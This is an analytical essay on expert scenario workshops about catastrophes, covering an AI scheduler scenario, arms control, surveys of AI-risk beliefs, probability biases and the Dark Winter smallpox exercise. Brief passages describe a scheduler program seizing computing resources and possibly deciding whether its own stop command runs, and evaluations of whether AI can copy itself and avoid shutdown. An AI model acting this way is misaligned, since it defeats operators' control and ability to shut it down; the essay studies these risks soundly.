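The machine-learning researcher would probably look at the test. According to Arizona State University's text, the learning software ran on dedicated machines during testing, so its decisions could not affect how much computing it got. Its decisions could affect this once an engineer changed the memory setting. The researcher would want a better test because this one had left out the feedback loop that mattered.

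The regulator would notice that an engineer changed an important setting months after the company had approved the system, and that apparently nobody had to test the system again or sign off on the change. The regulator would also ask who is liable if a hospital's tasks never run, and who has the authority to order the shutdown if the "remote locations" where somebody has to switch off servers by hand are abroad.

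Avin observes that physicists and mathematicians who write about AI tend to see the world in terms of information, models and mathematics. A physicist would want to know how fast the problem grows. If the scheduler's own runs take up 1% of the machines and double every hour, they will fill the whole system in less than seven hours. If they double every month, the company has more than half a year to notice. The right defence depends on the growth rate, which the text doesn't give. Hourly doubling calls for an automatic cut-off, whereas a monthly inspection might be enough for monthly doubling.

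The three would also use some of the text's words differently:

| Word | Machine-learning researcher | Regulator | Physicist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Software that chooses actions | Someone with authority to act for another person | No special meaning |
| Loss | A score that training tries to lower | Money or harm that somebody may have to pay for | Energy that escapes, often as heat |
| Power | How well a system achieves its goal | Legal authority, or a firm's hold over a market | Energy per second |
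| Monopoly | One program taking all the machines | One company dominating a market | No special meaning |

"Monopoly" might cause the most trouble, because the organisers labelled the scenario "Runaway Resource Monopoly". A regulator could easily spend several of the open discussion's 45 minutes on competition law before anybody noticed.

The scheduler text is a boundary object like the maps of California, since everyone gets the same outline and fills it in differently. The three would need something they could all use to turn the session into a trading zone, such as the rule that no program may decide whether its own stop command runs. The researcher could build that rule into the software, and the regulator could inspect it. The physicist could calculate how far the growth would get before the stop took effect, without knowing anything else about the program. They could do all this without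 agreeing on how likely the scenario is. They would become an epistemic community only if they adopted a common policy, such as making the rule law, and governments began to turn to them for advice.

### How arms control reached Moscow

Experts went that far in nuclear arms control. The main account is by Emanuel Adler (1992), an international relations scholar (not the Steven Adler who played the AI in a role-play).

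In the late 1950s and early 1960s, a loose group of American physicists, economists and strategists worked out a theory of arms control. They wanted above all to make it less likely that either side would use nuclear weapons, even if both kept a lot of them, whereas disarmers wanted to get rid of the weapons. Their oddest conclusion was that defending a country against missiles could be dangerous. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and thinks that 200 have to get through to deter an attack. Its rival builds a defence that stops 90% of them, so only 100 would get through. The country builds another 1,000 so that 200 would get through. That restores deterrence, but both sides have spent a fortune and the country has twice as many warheads. The defence is even more dangerous in a crisis, because the side that has it may be tempted to strike first and rely on it to stop whatever the other side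 has left.

Adler describes what happened next as a kind of evolution, in which experts produce ideas, politicians select some of them, and those persist in institutions and spread to other countries. The American government based its negotiations with the Soviets on the arms controllers' ideas, which became the starting point for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty that the two countries signed in 1972 to limit defenses against ballistic missiles.

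The Pugwash conferences were one of the channels to the Soviet Union. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, two Americans, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, presented the case for limiting missile defences. Their Soviet colleagues were mostly unconvinced. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was also unconvinced when the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made a similar argument to him in 1967. But Soviet scientists kept hearing the argument at meetings with people they had come to know, and some of them had access to officials at home. The treaty came eight years after Udaipur, which suggests that a single weekend meeting would have achieved very little.

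The Americans also disagreed among themselves. Adler found that their community was made up of several factions that shared some common ground and opposed the same intellectual and political rivals. Some hoped that arms control would eventually lead to disarmament, while others saw it as a way to make deterrence last. They could still push for the same treaty, so an epistemic community probably needs less agreement than Haas's definition implies.

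Scholars dispute how much the ideas mattered. Structural realists, who explain what states do mainly by the balance of power between them, can explain why the Soviets accepted limits without referring to scientists. Moscow's own missile defence was expensive and did not work very well. The Americans had started to build one too, which gave the Soviets a reason to want limits. By 1972 the Soviets had also roughly caught up in long-range missiles, so they would give up less by agreeing to a freeze. It is also hard to know whether Soviet scientists learned the argument from the Americans or worked it out themselves, since the arithmetic is not difficult. The Soviet government decided which of its scientists could attend Pugwash, so they may have been repeating its position both when they rejected the argument and when they later accepted it.

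The two explanations are compatible. Costs and missile numbers explain well why Soviet leaders wanted a deal by 1972, but they explain less well why the deal limited defences, which most people would consider the harmless part of an arsenal. The arms controllers had a reason for limiting defences, and by then people on both sides knew it.

### How to measure it

Wallach and colleagues call the Hastings workshops "seminal" but also say that nobody can measure how much the workshops contributed to the field's growing understanding of the issues. That may be true of a whole field, because nobody could pick out the effect of one meeting in a shift like the one between 2009 and 2015. In 2009 a panel of AI researchers led by Bart Selman and Eric Horvitz was generally sceptical that people might lose control of intelligent machines. By January 2015 Selman was saying that most AI researchers had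 some concern about superintelligence, and he attributed this to breakthroughs in computer perception and learning.

Organisers can much more easily find out what 30 participants understand on Friday and again on Sunday. They would need several tests, because the five kinds of result can change separately.

Organizers can check vocabulary by asking everyone to define a few words privately, such as "agent" and "loss", and comparing the answers. A harder test is to have participants restate an opponent's argument until the opponent is satisfied with it. This tests their grasp of the reasoning as well as the words, but opponents who have just socialized may be too polite to object. *Interactional expertise and the imitation game* (Evans and Collins, 2010) discusses a method that could help. In Harry Collins's version, as Galison describes it, an outsider tries to pass as a gravitational-wave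 physicist in a conversation without any mathematics. A workshop could give regulators two unsigned statements of their own case, one by a fellow regulator and one by a programmer. If the regulators do no better than chance at telling which is which, the programmers have understood the case.

To compare what participants think causes what, the organisers can ask each of them to draw the scenario as boxes joined by arrows. If one person draws eight arrows and another draws six, and four of them are the same, there are ten different arrows and the overlap is 40%. The organisers can repeat this at the end to see whether the overlap has grown. They should also look at which arrows are still in dispute, since a single missing arrow may explain the whole disagreement. Finding out whether participants know who knows what is simpler. The organisers can list some technical questions, ask each participant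 whom they would call about them, and check whether those people could answer.

For probabilities, the usual measure is the spread of estimates before and after the workshop. It is more useful if participants also guess one another's estimates. Suppose a programmer thinks there is a 5% chance of a serious scheduler accident within ten years, and a regulator thinks it is 40%. On Friday the programmer guesses that the regulator will say 10%, and the regulator guesses that the programmer will say 30%. On Sunday they guess 35% and 10%. Neither has changed their own estimate, so the spread is still 35 points, but the average error in their guesses has fallen from 27.5 points to 5. They now know much better where they disagree. If both instead say 20% on Sunday because a famous physicist said it at dinner, the spread falls to zero even though they may have understood nothing.

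Workshops need a separate test of agreement on action, because people who assign the same probabilities may still want different things. Participants could each divide 100 points among the proposed measures, again in private, so that nobody defers to the most senior person.

The organisers should also give the tests to some similar people who read the briefing book but do not attend the workshop. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the participants learned from one another or from the reading. They should repeat the tests about six months later, when everybody has gone back to colleagues who use the words in the old way.

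## Do participants come to understand or agree with one another?

Nobody seems to have published a proper test of whether scenario workshops help participants understand one another. Most of the record is organisers' impressions and what a few participants told reporters afterwards. Organisers rarely question participants before the event, compare them with similar people who did not attend, or question them again months later. The best evidence therefore comes from other activities, including a forecasting tournament, a public lecture and several surveys, all of which differ from a workshop in important ways.

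### What the organisers of AI games know

Organisers have probably written more about Intelligence Rising, a role-play about an AI race, than about any other AI exercise. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) described more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants, and called the preliminary findings promising, based on informal feedback from players. CSER's web page *Intelligence Rising* mentions surveys before and after each exercise, and academic publications to come "shortly". Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mentioned a separate study with surveys and interviews, but its results do not seem to have appeared yet.

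The evidence so far consists of the facilitators' impressions from 43 games. They thought players became humbler about planning and better understood why rival governments and companies behave as they do. The second effect would be a real gain in understanding if a test confirmed it. But the facilitators also doubted that a confident portrayal of a role was necessarily accurate. A player could leave feeling that they understand the Chinese government's motives better and still be wrong about them.

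Even good surveys wouldn't settle what counts as success. According to CSER, one of the game's aims is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to players. If players leave more worried, the game has worked as intended, but that doesn't show that they understand one another better or that their new opinion is closer to the truth.

### Do experts share a vocabulary?

Organizers of a workshop on AI disasters cannot assume that its AI experts all know the same concepts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea, behind the Arizona scheduler scenario, that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals. Another 21% knew the term well or fairly well. The abstract's statement that only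 21% had heard of it overstates how unfamiliar the term was. The safety researchers knew less than the other respondents about some standard ideas in machine learning.

Experts who did not know the safety terms also tended to worry less about AI. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, a glossary might help a lot. But the causation could easily run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

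Field also ran a small experiment on whether short readings change opinions. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss extinction. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. This was a weak test, since only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes. Still, organisers should not expect much from briefing materials that participants only skim.

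Experts can also interpret the same survey question differently. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of risk, including the risk to the welfare of AI systems. The comments showed that some experts were thinking about harm to AI systems and others about harm to people, so the researchers left these ratings out of their main charts. Without the comments, they might have averaged answers to two different questions, and a workshop facilitator who asks for a show of hands runs the same risk.

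### Do they learn one another's reasons?

People can use the same words and still reason from different starting points. Field found that experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a tool that people control, while those in the other saw future AI as an agent that might resist control. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, divides such differences into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Better vocabulary can remove only the definitional ones. To resolve the others, participants at least have to learn what the other side thinks and why.

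The most informative study of this question is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 22 people with very different views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance at 20%. The sceptics, most of whom were "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, put it at 0.12%. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, far longer than a weekend workshop.

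Participants had to find cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But by the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the two sides, roughly 20 percentage points, by only about one point. Neither side moved much towards the other during the project.

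The two groups learned to summarise each other's arguments well and found that they disagreed less than the headline numbers suggest. When they considered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a huge fall in population or well-being, the sceptics put the risk from AI at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI might do terrible damage and what form the damage would take. A workshop with this result would have produced much shared understanding but almost no convergence.

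The study has no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much the collaboration contributed. Some participants may have known the other side's arguments before they started. The organisers also chose people because they disagreed and asked them to explain the disagreement. Most workshops give participants a scenario instead, and participants can easily spend a day improving defences against a cyber weapon without discovering that they disagree about whether it will ever exist.

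### Do their probabilities converge?

A larger study had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews a contest that ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts in four stages, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that helped others forecast better, which gave them reason both to persuade and to listen.

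Few participants changed their minds. At the end, the experts gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill roughly a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 9%. The gap was widest on AI. The experts gave a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 0.38%. Participants argued in writing, over months, without a common scenario. Face-to-face discussion might have changed more minds, though perhaps for worse reasons.

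Unlike most workshops, the tournament also produced forecasts that could be checked. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Overall, the experts and superforecasters did about equally well on these questions. Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress. On average, the experts had given the AI outcomes that occurred a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters would have done better on the AI questions if they had moved towards the experts' views.

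Somebody can foresee that AI will soon solve hard mathematics problems and still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the checked forecasts don't show whether the experts are right about extinction, which is the main dispute.

Opinions changed more at a public lecture. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed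 surveys both before and after the event.

They had to choose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This sounds dramatic, but 61% of respondents stayed in the same range, and the mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended heavily on how much people said they already knew:

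| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The "expert" row depends on two people who lowered their estimates, and participants described their own expertise. The overall pattern is still fairly clear, and it means that the event widened the gap between the groups' estimates. Before the lecture, familiarity had no significant relationship with participants' estimates. Afterwards, less familiar participants tended to give higher ones.

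Kestin and Soares also found that confidence rose, most of all among people with little prior familiarity, and they interpret this as greater clarity. A persuasive speaker could equally explain the rise. Specialists' estimates on the question differ by a factor of 160, so some newcomers might reasonably have become less sure after an hour on it. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and may have felt some pressure to agree with it even in an anonymous poll. Soares both gave the talk and helped write up the results.

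In a lecture, unlike a workshop, one person does most of the talking. But some workshops come close to a lecture, such as when a famous specialist opens the weekend with a long presentation and half the guests are new to the subject. The organisers should then expect something like the Harvard result, and should not mistake it for mutual understanding or agreement.

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi survey of 272 experts, who never met, in three anonymous rounds between September and November 2025. The researchers defined consensus strictly for two sets of ratings, how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to be exactly on it.

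Experts reached that standard mostly at the ends of the scale. They reached consensus 81% of the time when the median rating of a group's vulnerability was 5, but only 14% of the time when it was 3. The scale may explain part of this, because people who differ about just how extreme a danger is all have to give it the same top rating.

The published article gives the experts' final ratings but not how far these had moved between rounds, so it doesn't show whether their judgements converged. Somebody could check this using the public data, but the result would need careful interpretation. The questionnaire filled in people's previous answers for them, which made it easy to leave everything unchanged. Also, 58 of the 272 experts dropped out before the end, and if they were mostly dissenters, the spread of ratings would have shrunk without anybody changing their mind.

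The experts still disagreed sharply at the end. Most expected each risk to do substantial harm, but their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, differed widely. When they picked their top three concerns, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration as a way to resolve the disagreements that the Delphi method could not. Such a collaboration will more likely explain the disagreements than end them, since the 22 participants in the earlier one changed their views so little.

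### Can they agree on what to do?

Participants seem to agree more easily on action than on probabilities. For most of the 24 risks, the Delphi experts thought that the developers of general-purpose AI and the governments and regulators overseeing them had the most responsibility to act. They disagreed more about companies that supply computing power or data. Saeri and colleagues point out that this dispute is largely about values. More evidence could show who is likely to suffer from a risk, but not who ought to pay for preventing it.

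People who work in national security show the same mix of agreement and disagreement. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 of them for *AI and the Future of National Security*, with support from the Future of Life Institute. A majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they personally found acceptable, and they generally preferred caution to speed. But they disagreed about whether people would notice a loss of control over AI before it mattered, and about what form it would take. A workshop could probably get such a group to sign a statement in favour of more testing quickly, but it would be harder and more useful to find out what each of them wants the tests to detect.

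### Why agreement can be a bad sign

Convergence of opinion can make a group's estimate less accurate, even though organisers like to see it. Suppose 25 people estimate the chance of some disaster, and each is typically wrong by 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, many of them cancel out, and the average estimate will typically be wrong by only 4 points (20 ÷ √25). If everyone instead politely adopts the first speaker's number, the group's estimate will typically be wrong by 20 points. The other 24 people's information is lost, but the estimate looks more convincing because the group is unanimous.

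Experts' errors are never fully independent, least of all when everyone has read the same briefing book, which makes it more important to protect the independence that remains. Organisers can do this easily by collecting private estimates before anyone speaks. This also lets them see later whose estimates moved towards whose.

Convergence can also be a good sign. If a bank regulator explains that exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, a programmer who didn't know this should lower their estimate of how far a crash would spread. The programmer can then name the fact that changed their mind, and will probably still hold the new view in private months later. Someone who deferred to a senior guest may struggle to give a reason and may not keep the new view. It also helps to check whose opinion the group moved towards. On trading rules, it should be the regulator's, even if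 a more eminent guest spoke first.

A lasting disagreement may be reasonable. The two camps in the adversarial collaboration could explain each other's views, and they had found that little they expected to learn by 2030 would settle the matter. For a minister, this means that waiting a few years for the experts to agree is probably a bad plan, and that a policy has to either make sense to people on both sides or choose between them. But organisers shouldn't treat every failure to agree as a sign of healthy independence. The superforecasters in the tournament had access to the experts' arguments about AI progress and mostly did not change their forecasts, which were less accurate as a result.

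### A trial that organisers could run

A proper test would not be very difficult. The organisers could recruit, say, 120 suitable people, give them all a first questionnaire, and pair them by profession and by how worried they were about the scenario. They would then toss a coin to decide which member of each pair attended the workshop. The other would get only the briefing book, but should also write answers to its discussion questions, because otherwise the workshop participants might do better simply from having spent longer on the problem.

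Busy officials may object to having their place decided by chance. The organisers could promise the readers places at a second workshop after the trial ends. If a particular minister or laureate must attend, the organisers can invite that person anyway and leave that person's answers out of the results.

The 60 participants should not all meet in one room. People who attend the same workshop influence one another, so their results are not 60 separate pieces of evidence. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of participants by

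1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from which group a person was in. If ρ is 0.05, two workshops of 30 people give 60 ÷ 2.45, or about as much information as 24 independent people. Six workshops of ten give 60 ÷ 1.45, or about 41. Groups of ten are also realistic, since the groups that prepared each scenario in Arizona were about that size.

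The organisers would have to choose their main measure in advance, so that they could not pick whichever result looked best. A good choice is how accurately people can guess the estimates of specialists in other fields. Participants will have heard one another's opinions, so they would have an unfair advantage over the comparison group if the task were to guess what other participants think. Both groups should therefore guess the views of the same outside panel of programmers, regulators and physicists who attend none of the workshops. The panel could also judge how well people state the case for each profession's view, without knowing who wrote each statement or which writers had attended a workshop.

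With these numbers, the trial would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of a little under 0.6 standard deviations. That is eight or nine percentage points if people's guessing errors have a standard deviation of 15 points. The trial could miss a smaller benefit, but a benefit that small might not justify bringing 60 specialists together for a weekend.

The same questionnaire can test participants' vocabulary, their views on causes, the actions they prefer and whether they know whom to call. None of the studies above covered contacts, although new contacts may be the most reliable benefit of a workshop. The organisers should also record how far participants' own probability estimates converge, but should not count this as success or failure.

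Participants would answer the questions before the workshop, just after it and six months later. The last round matters most and will be the hardest to complete. The Delphi study lost 21% of its experts in about two months, and the same loss would leave the trial with 95 of its 120 people. Those who thought the workshop was a waste of time would be the most likely not to reply, so the organisers should pay people for their final answers and compare the early answers of people who stayed with those of people who dropped out.

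If the participants do better than the readers on the Sunday but not six months later, the organisers will need to keep the groups in touch or accept that the benefit is temporary. If the readers do just as well throughout, the money for flights and hotels would be better spent on the briefing book.

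## How vivid scenarios distort judgement

A briefing book that gets specialists talking can also make them worse at judging how likely the disaster it describes is. The details give each reader something to check and make the story more believable. But every added detail lowers the probability of the whole story, because one more thing has to happen.

### Five steps at 50%

The war text in the Arizona briefing book suggests a chain like this. Somebody forges a statement by a national leader. The other side's analysts believe it. Nobody manages to check it in time. The other side attacks. The leader's country then strikes back instead of looking for a way out. Suppose each of these five steps has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole chain is

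0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031,

or about 3%. Readers who find every step believable may feel that the war is about as likely as any one of them. Even at 80% a step, the chain would happen only a third of the time.

But the 3% is only the chance of war by this route, and there may be many others. Ten routes with a 3% chance each add up to 30% if only one of them can happen. Multiplying can also mislead people who doubt the danger. A sceptic who divides a story into ten steps and gives each a 70% chance will get less than 3% for the whole story, but the later steps may be nearly certain once the first few have happened.

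### Why details persuade

The best-known demonstration concerns an imaginary woman called Linda, who studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and went on anti-nuclear protests. Respondents were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011) reports that 85% chose the second description, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

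The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who published the experiment in 1983, called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Statistical training made it less common, but in one version of the experiment, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made it.

Expertise in the subject did not help much either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors to rank patients' possible symptoms by likelihood. One problem described a patient with a blood clot in the lung, for whom partial paralysis is very unusual and shortness of breath is typical. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the unusual and typical symptoms together as more likely than the unusual one alone.

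Linda's case depends on a stereotype, but a plausible cause has the same effect, and scenarios contain many causes. In another experiment, students read about Mr P., a businessman under police investigation. One group judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee. The other judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, and ranked this higher, even though the first description covers every possible motive. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive makes an event seem more likely especially when the motive explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader, which are the qualities a good scenario writer looks for in a cause.

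Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average was 0.14%. The others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though an invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone.

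The psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes a related problem in scenario exercises with political experts. He asked specialists to consider several possible futures for a country, such as Quebec leaving Canada, and to imagine more specific ways each might come about. The more they imagined, the more probability they assigned, until the total for mutually exclusive futures came to well over 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

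Suppose an expert gives Quebec a 30% chance of leaving Canada and a 70% chance of staying. She then reads three stories about how it might leave, and judges each 20% likely, and three about how it might stay, and judges each 30% likely. Her estimates now add up to 150%. If she divides each by 1.5 to bring the total back to 100%, her estimate of the chance of leaving rises from 30% to 40%, though she has learned no new facts about Quebec.

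### The opposite error

Defenders of scenarios reply that people normally underestimate the probability of unfamiliar dangers, so a vivid story may bring their estimates closer to the truth. The Istanbul result is compatible with this. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who read nothing about Poland may have forgotten an obvious way for relations to collapse, so their 0.14% may have been too low. The doctors' error can't be explained this way, because each of them ranked both possibilities on the same list.

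Tversky and Kahneman accepted part of the reply. They thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is possible, but a poor main tool for estimating probabilities. One reason is that stories favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps. A careful plan can also fail in dozens of ways, each unlikely, and these are hard to combine into one gripping story.

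Some risks really are neglected. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, for example, greatly underestimated AI progress. In 2019, American officials rehearsed their response to an influenza pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. Many people would have found that scenario far-fetched a few months before Covid. But it is easy to remember the exercise that came close and forget the ones about disasters that never happened.

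Which error is worse probably depends on how much the reader has already thought about the danger. A minister who has never considered a forged declaration of war may be treating its probability as zero, and a story will help correct that. Someone who has just spent a weekend on the scenario is more likely to overestimate its probability. The distortion may also be small for people with settled views, since the AI experts in Field's experiment barely changed their opinions after a short reading.

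### Dark Winter and the number ten

In June 2001, twelve participants, most of them current or former senior officials, met at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington for Dark Winter, an exercise in which they played the US National Security Council during a smallpox attack. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. The severity of the simulated outbreak depended largely on one number.

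The organisers assumed that terrorists had infected 3,000 people in shopping malls in three cities and that each infected person would infect ten more, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002). In the script, Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), a chart shown to the players in the last session projects 3 million cases and a million deaths by the fourth round of infections, less than two months after the first patients fell ill. The chart shows the worst case, in which no more vaccine arrived and the authorities could not contain the disease.

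The first row below is the organisers' projection. The others use the same arithmetic with lower rates.

| Each patient infects | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 3 people | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 2 people | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |

Reducing the number of people each smallpox patient infects from ten to three removes 97% of the cases in the fourth round. Leitenberg's *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) gives three as the historical average (his criticism is summarised in a Carnegie Endowment review, 2006). *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination*, a modelling study, treats two to five as plausible. J. Michael Lane, who had run the American government's smallpox eradication programme, told Scientific American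 (*Uncertain Threat*) that patients rarely infected more than two or three others, because most were too ill to leave their beds by the time they became infectious. He also called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively.

*Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (Barrett, 2006) traces the organisers' figure of ten new infections per patient to 34 outbreaks in Europe between 1958 and 1973, which began after travellers brought smallpox back from abroad. In Yugoslavia in 1972, one pilgrim returning from Mecca apparently infected 11 people, but none of the 37 passengers on his bus or the 21 members of his household. Defenders of a high rate also cite a German hospital where one patient with a cough infected 19 others. Ten may therefore be a fair figure for an undiagnosed first patient, but it is much harder to defend for the third and fourth rounds of infection,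 when doctors across the country would be looking for smallpox.

The players could not easily object. Barrett writes that they did not know the assumptions behind the epidemic, and the information they were given was even more alarming. They were told in a slide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense script that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others.

*Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) defends the exercise by saying that its assumptions "were not intended to be definitive mathematical predictors or models", as quoted by CIDRAP News. The exercise was meant to find out what leaders would struggle with. This is a good defence of some of its lessons. Keating discovered that he knew nothing about a disease that could devastate his state, and he and the federal government quarrelled over who could close its borders. Neither problem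 depends on whether a patient infects three people or ten. The defence doesn't work for the 3 million cases. The script calls its projections "highly speculative", but Scientific American later reported the total as what the scenario "predicts".

Lowering the transmission rate did not make the next exercise much less frightening. In January 2005, Tara O'Toole's new centre held Atlantic Storm, in which the former secretary of state Madeleine Albright and 11 senior Europeans faced smallpox attacks in several cities on one day. The organisers used a transmission ratio of "1-3", which Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* described as relatively conservative. The players still heard warnings of 660,000 potential victims, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005). This time Leitenberg objected to the assumption that terrorists could easily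 make and spread smallpox as a dry powder, which neither the American nor the Soviet weapons programme had managed. Correcting one number may therefore leave a scenario's frightening result dependent on another assumption.

### Did Dark Winter change policy?

Participants testified to Congress about the exercise, and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, mentioned it repeatedly. Vice-President Dick Cheney and his aide Lewis Libby had a briefing on it shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Barrett credits such briefings with winning support for a national smallpox vaccination campaign.

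The campaign followed in December 2002, when the White House announced that it would vaccinate about half a million military personnel and then offer the vaccine to a similar number of health workers. That June, the government's advisory committee on vaccines had recommended a much smaller programme, and its chairman had suggested up to 20,000 people. The civilian part stalled in mid-2003, after fewer than 40,000 health workers had been vaccinated. Several hospitals had refused to participate, and overestimating the danger had exposed people to a vaccine with reported heart complications.

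But the exercise may have had little to do with the decision. Anthrax letters had killed people in the autumn of 2001, and those deaths did more than any simulation to make a biological attack seem real. Libby told the Washington Post that the briefing was dramatic but that "we were well on this road already", a remark Scahill repeats in *Germ Boys and Yes Men*. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) reports that Cheney favoured vaccinating widely before any attack, but that there is little information about how the most senior officials decided. Dark Winter probably gave people who already wanted mass vaccination a memorable way to argue for it.

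Near the end of the exercise, players also received a memo in which an Iraqi defector blamed Iraq for the attack. The memo described the claim as highly credible, though there was no forensic evidence for it. Barrett objects that this brought a political agenda into an exercise about public health. The attacker's identity did not affect how smallpox would spread, but it was politically sensitive in 2002, when the government was preparing for war with Iraq.

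### The AI companies' "day after"

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report from October, describes how leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies also privately work through what the public and politicians would do after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. An OpenAI spokesperson said its teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

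Five days later, Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, replied that people who work on cybersecurity policy had been through this before. In his account, somebody describes a catastrophe as inevitable and says that only its aftermath will make Washington act. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat, reasoning that such serious people would not otherwise be rehearsing for it. The name "The Day After" comes from a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND borrowed it for cyber exercises in the 1990s and now uses it for its exercises on AGI.

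Lawson's best example is a scenario from a 1996 RAND study, in which Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States during a Middle East crisis. Thirty years later the United States was at war with Iran, and cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

He is right that a rehearsal is not evidence of a threat, but the worry behind it may be evidence of one. An executive who has watched an unreleased model break into a computer system knows something that outsiders don't. But if an executive is worried mainly because she spent an afternoon imagining a blackout, a journalist who cites her worry as evidence is using the scenario to support itself. Readers of the Axios report can't tell which kind of worry it describes.

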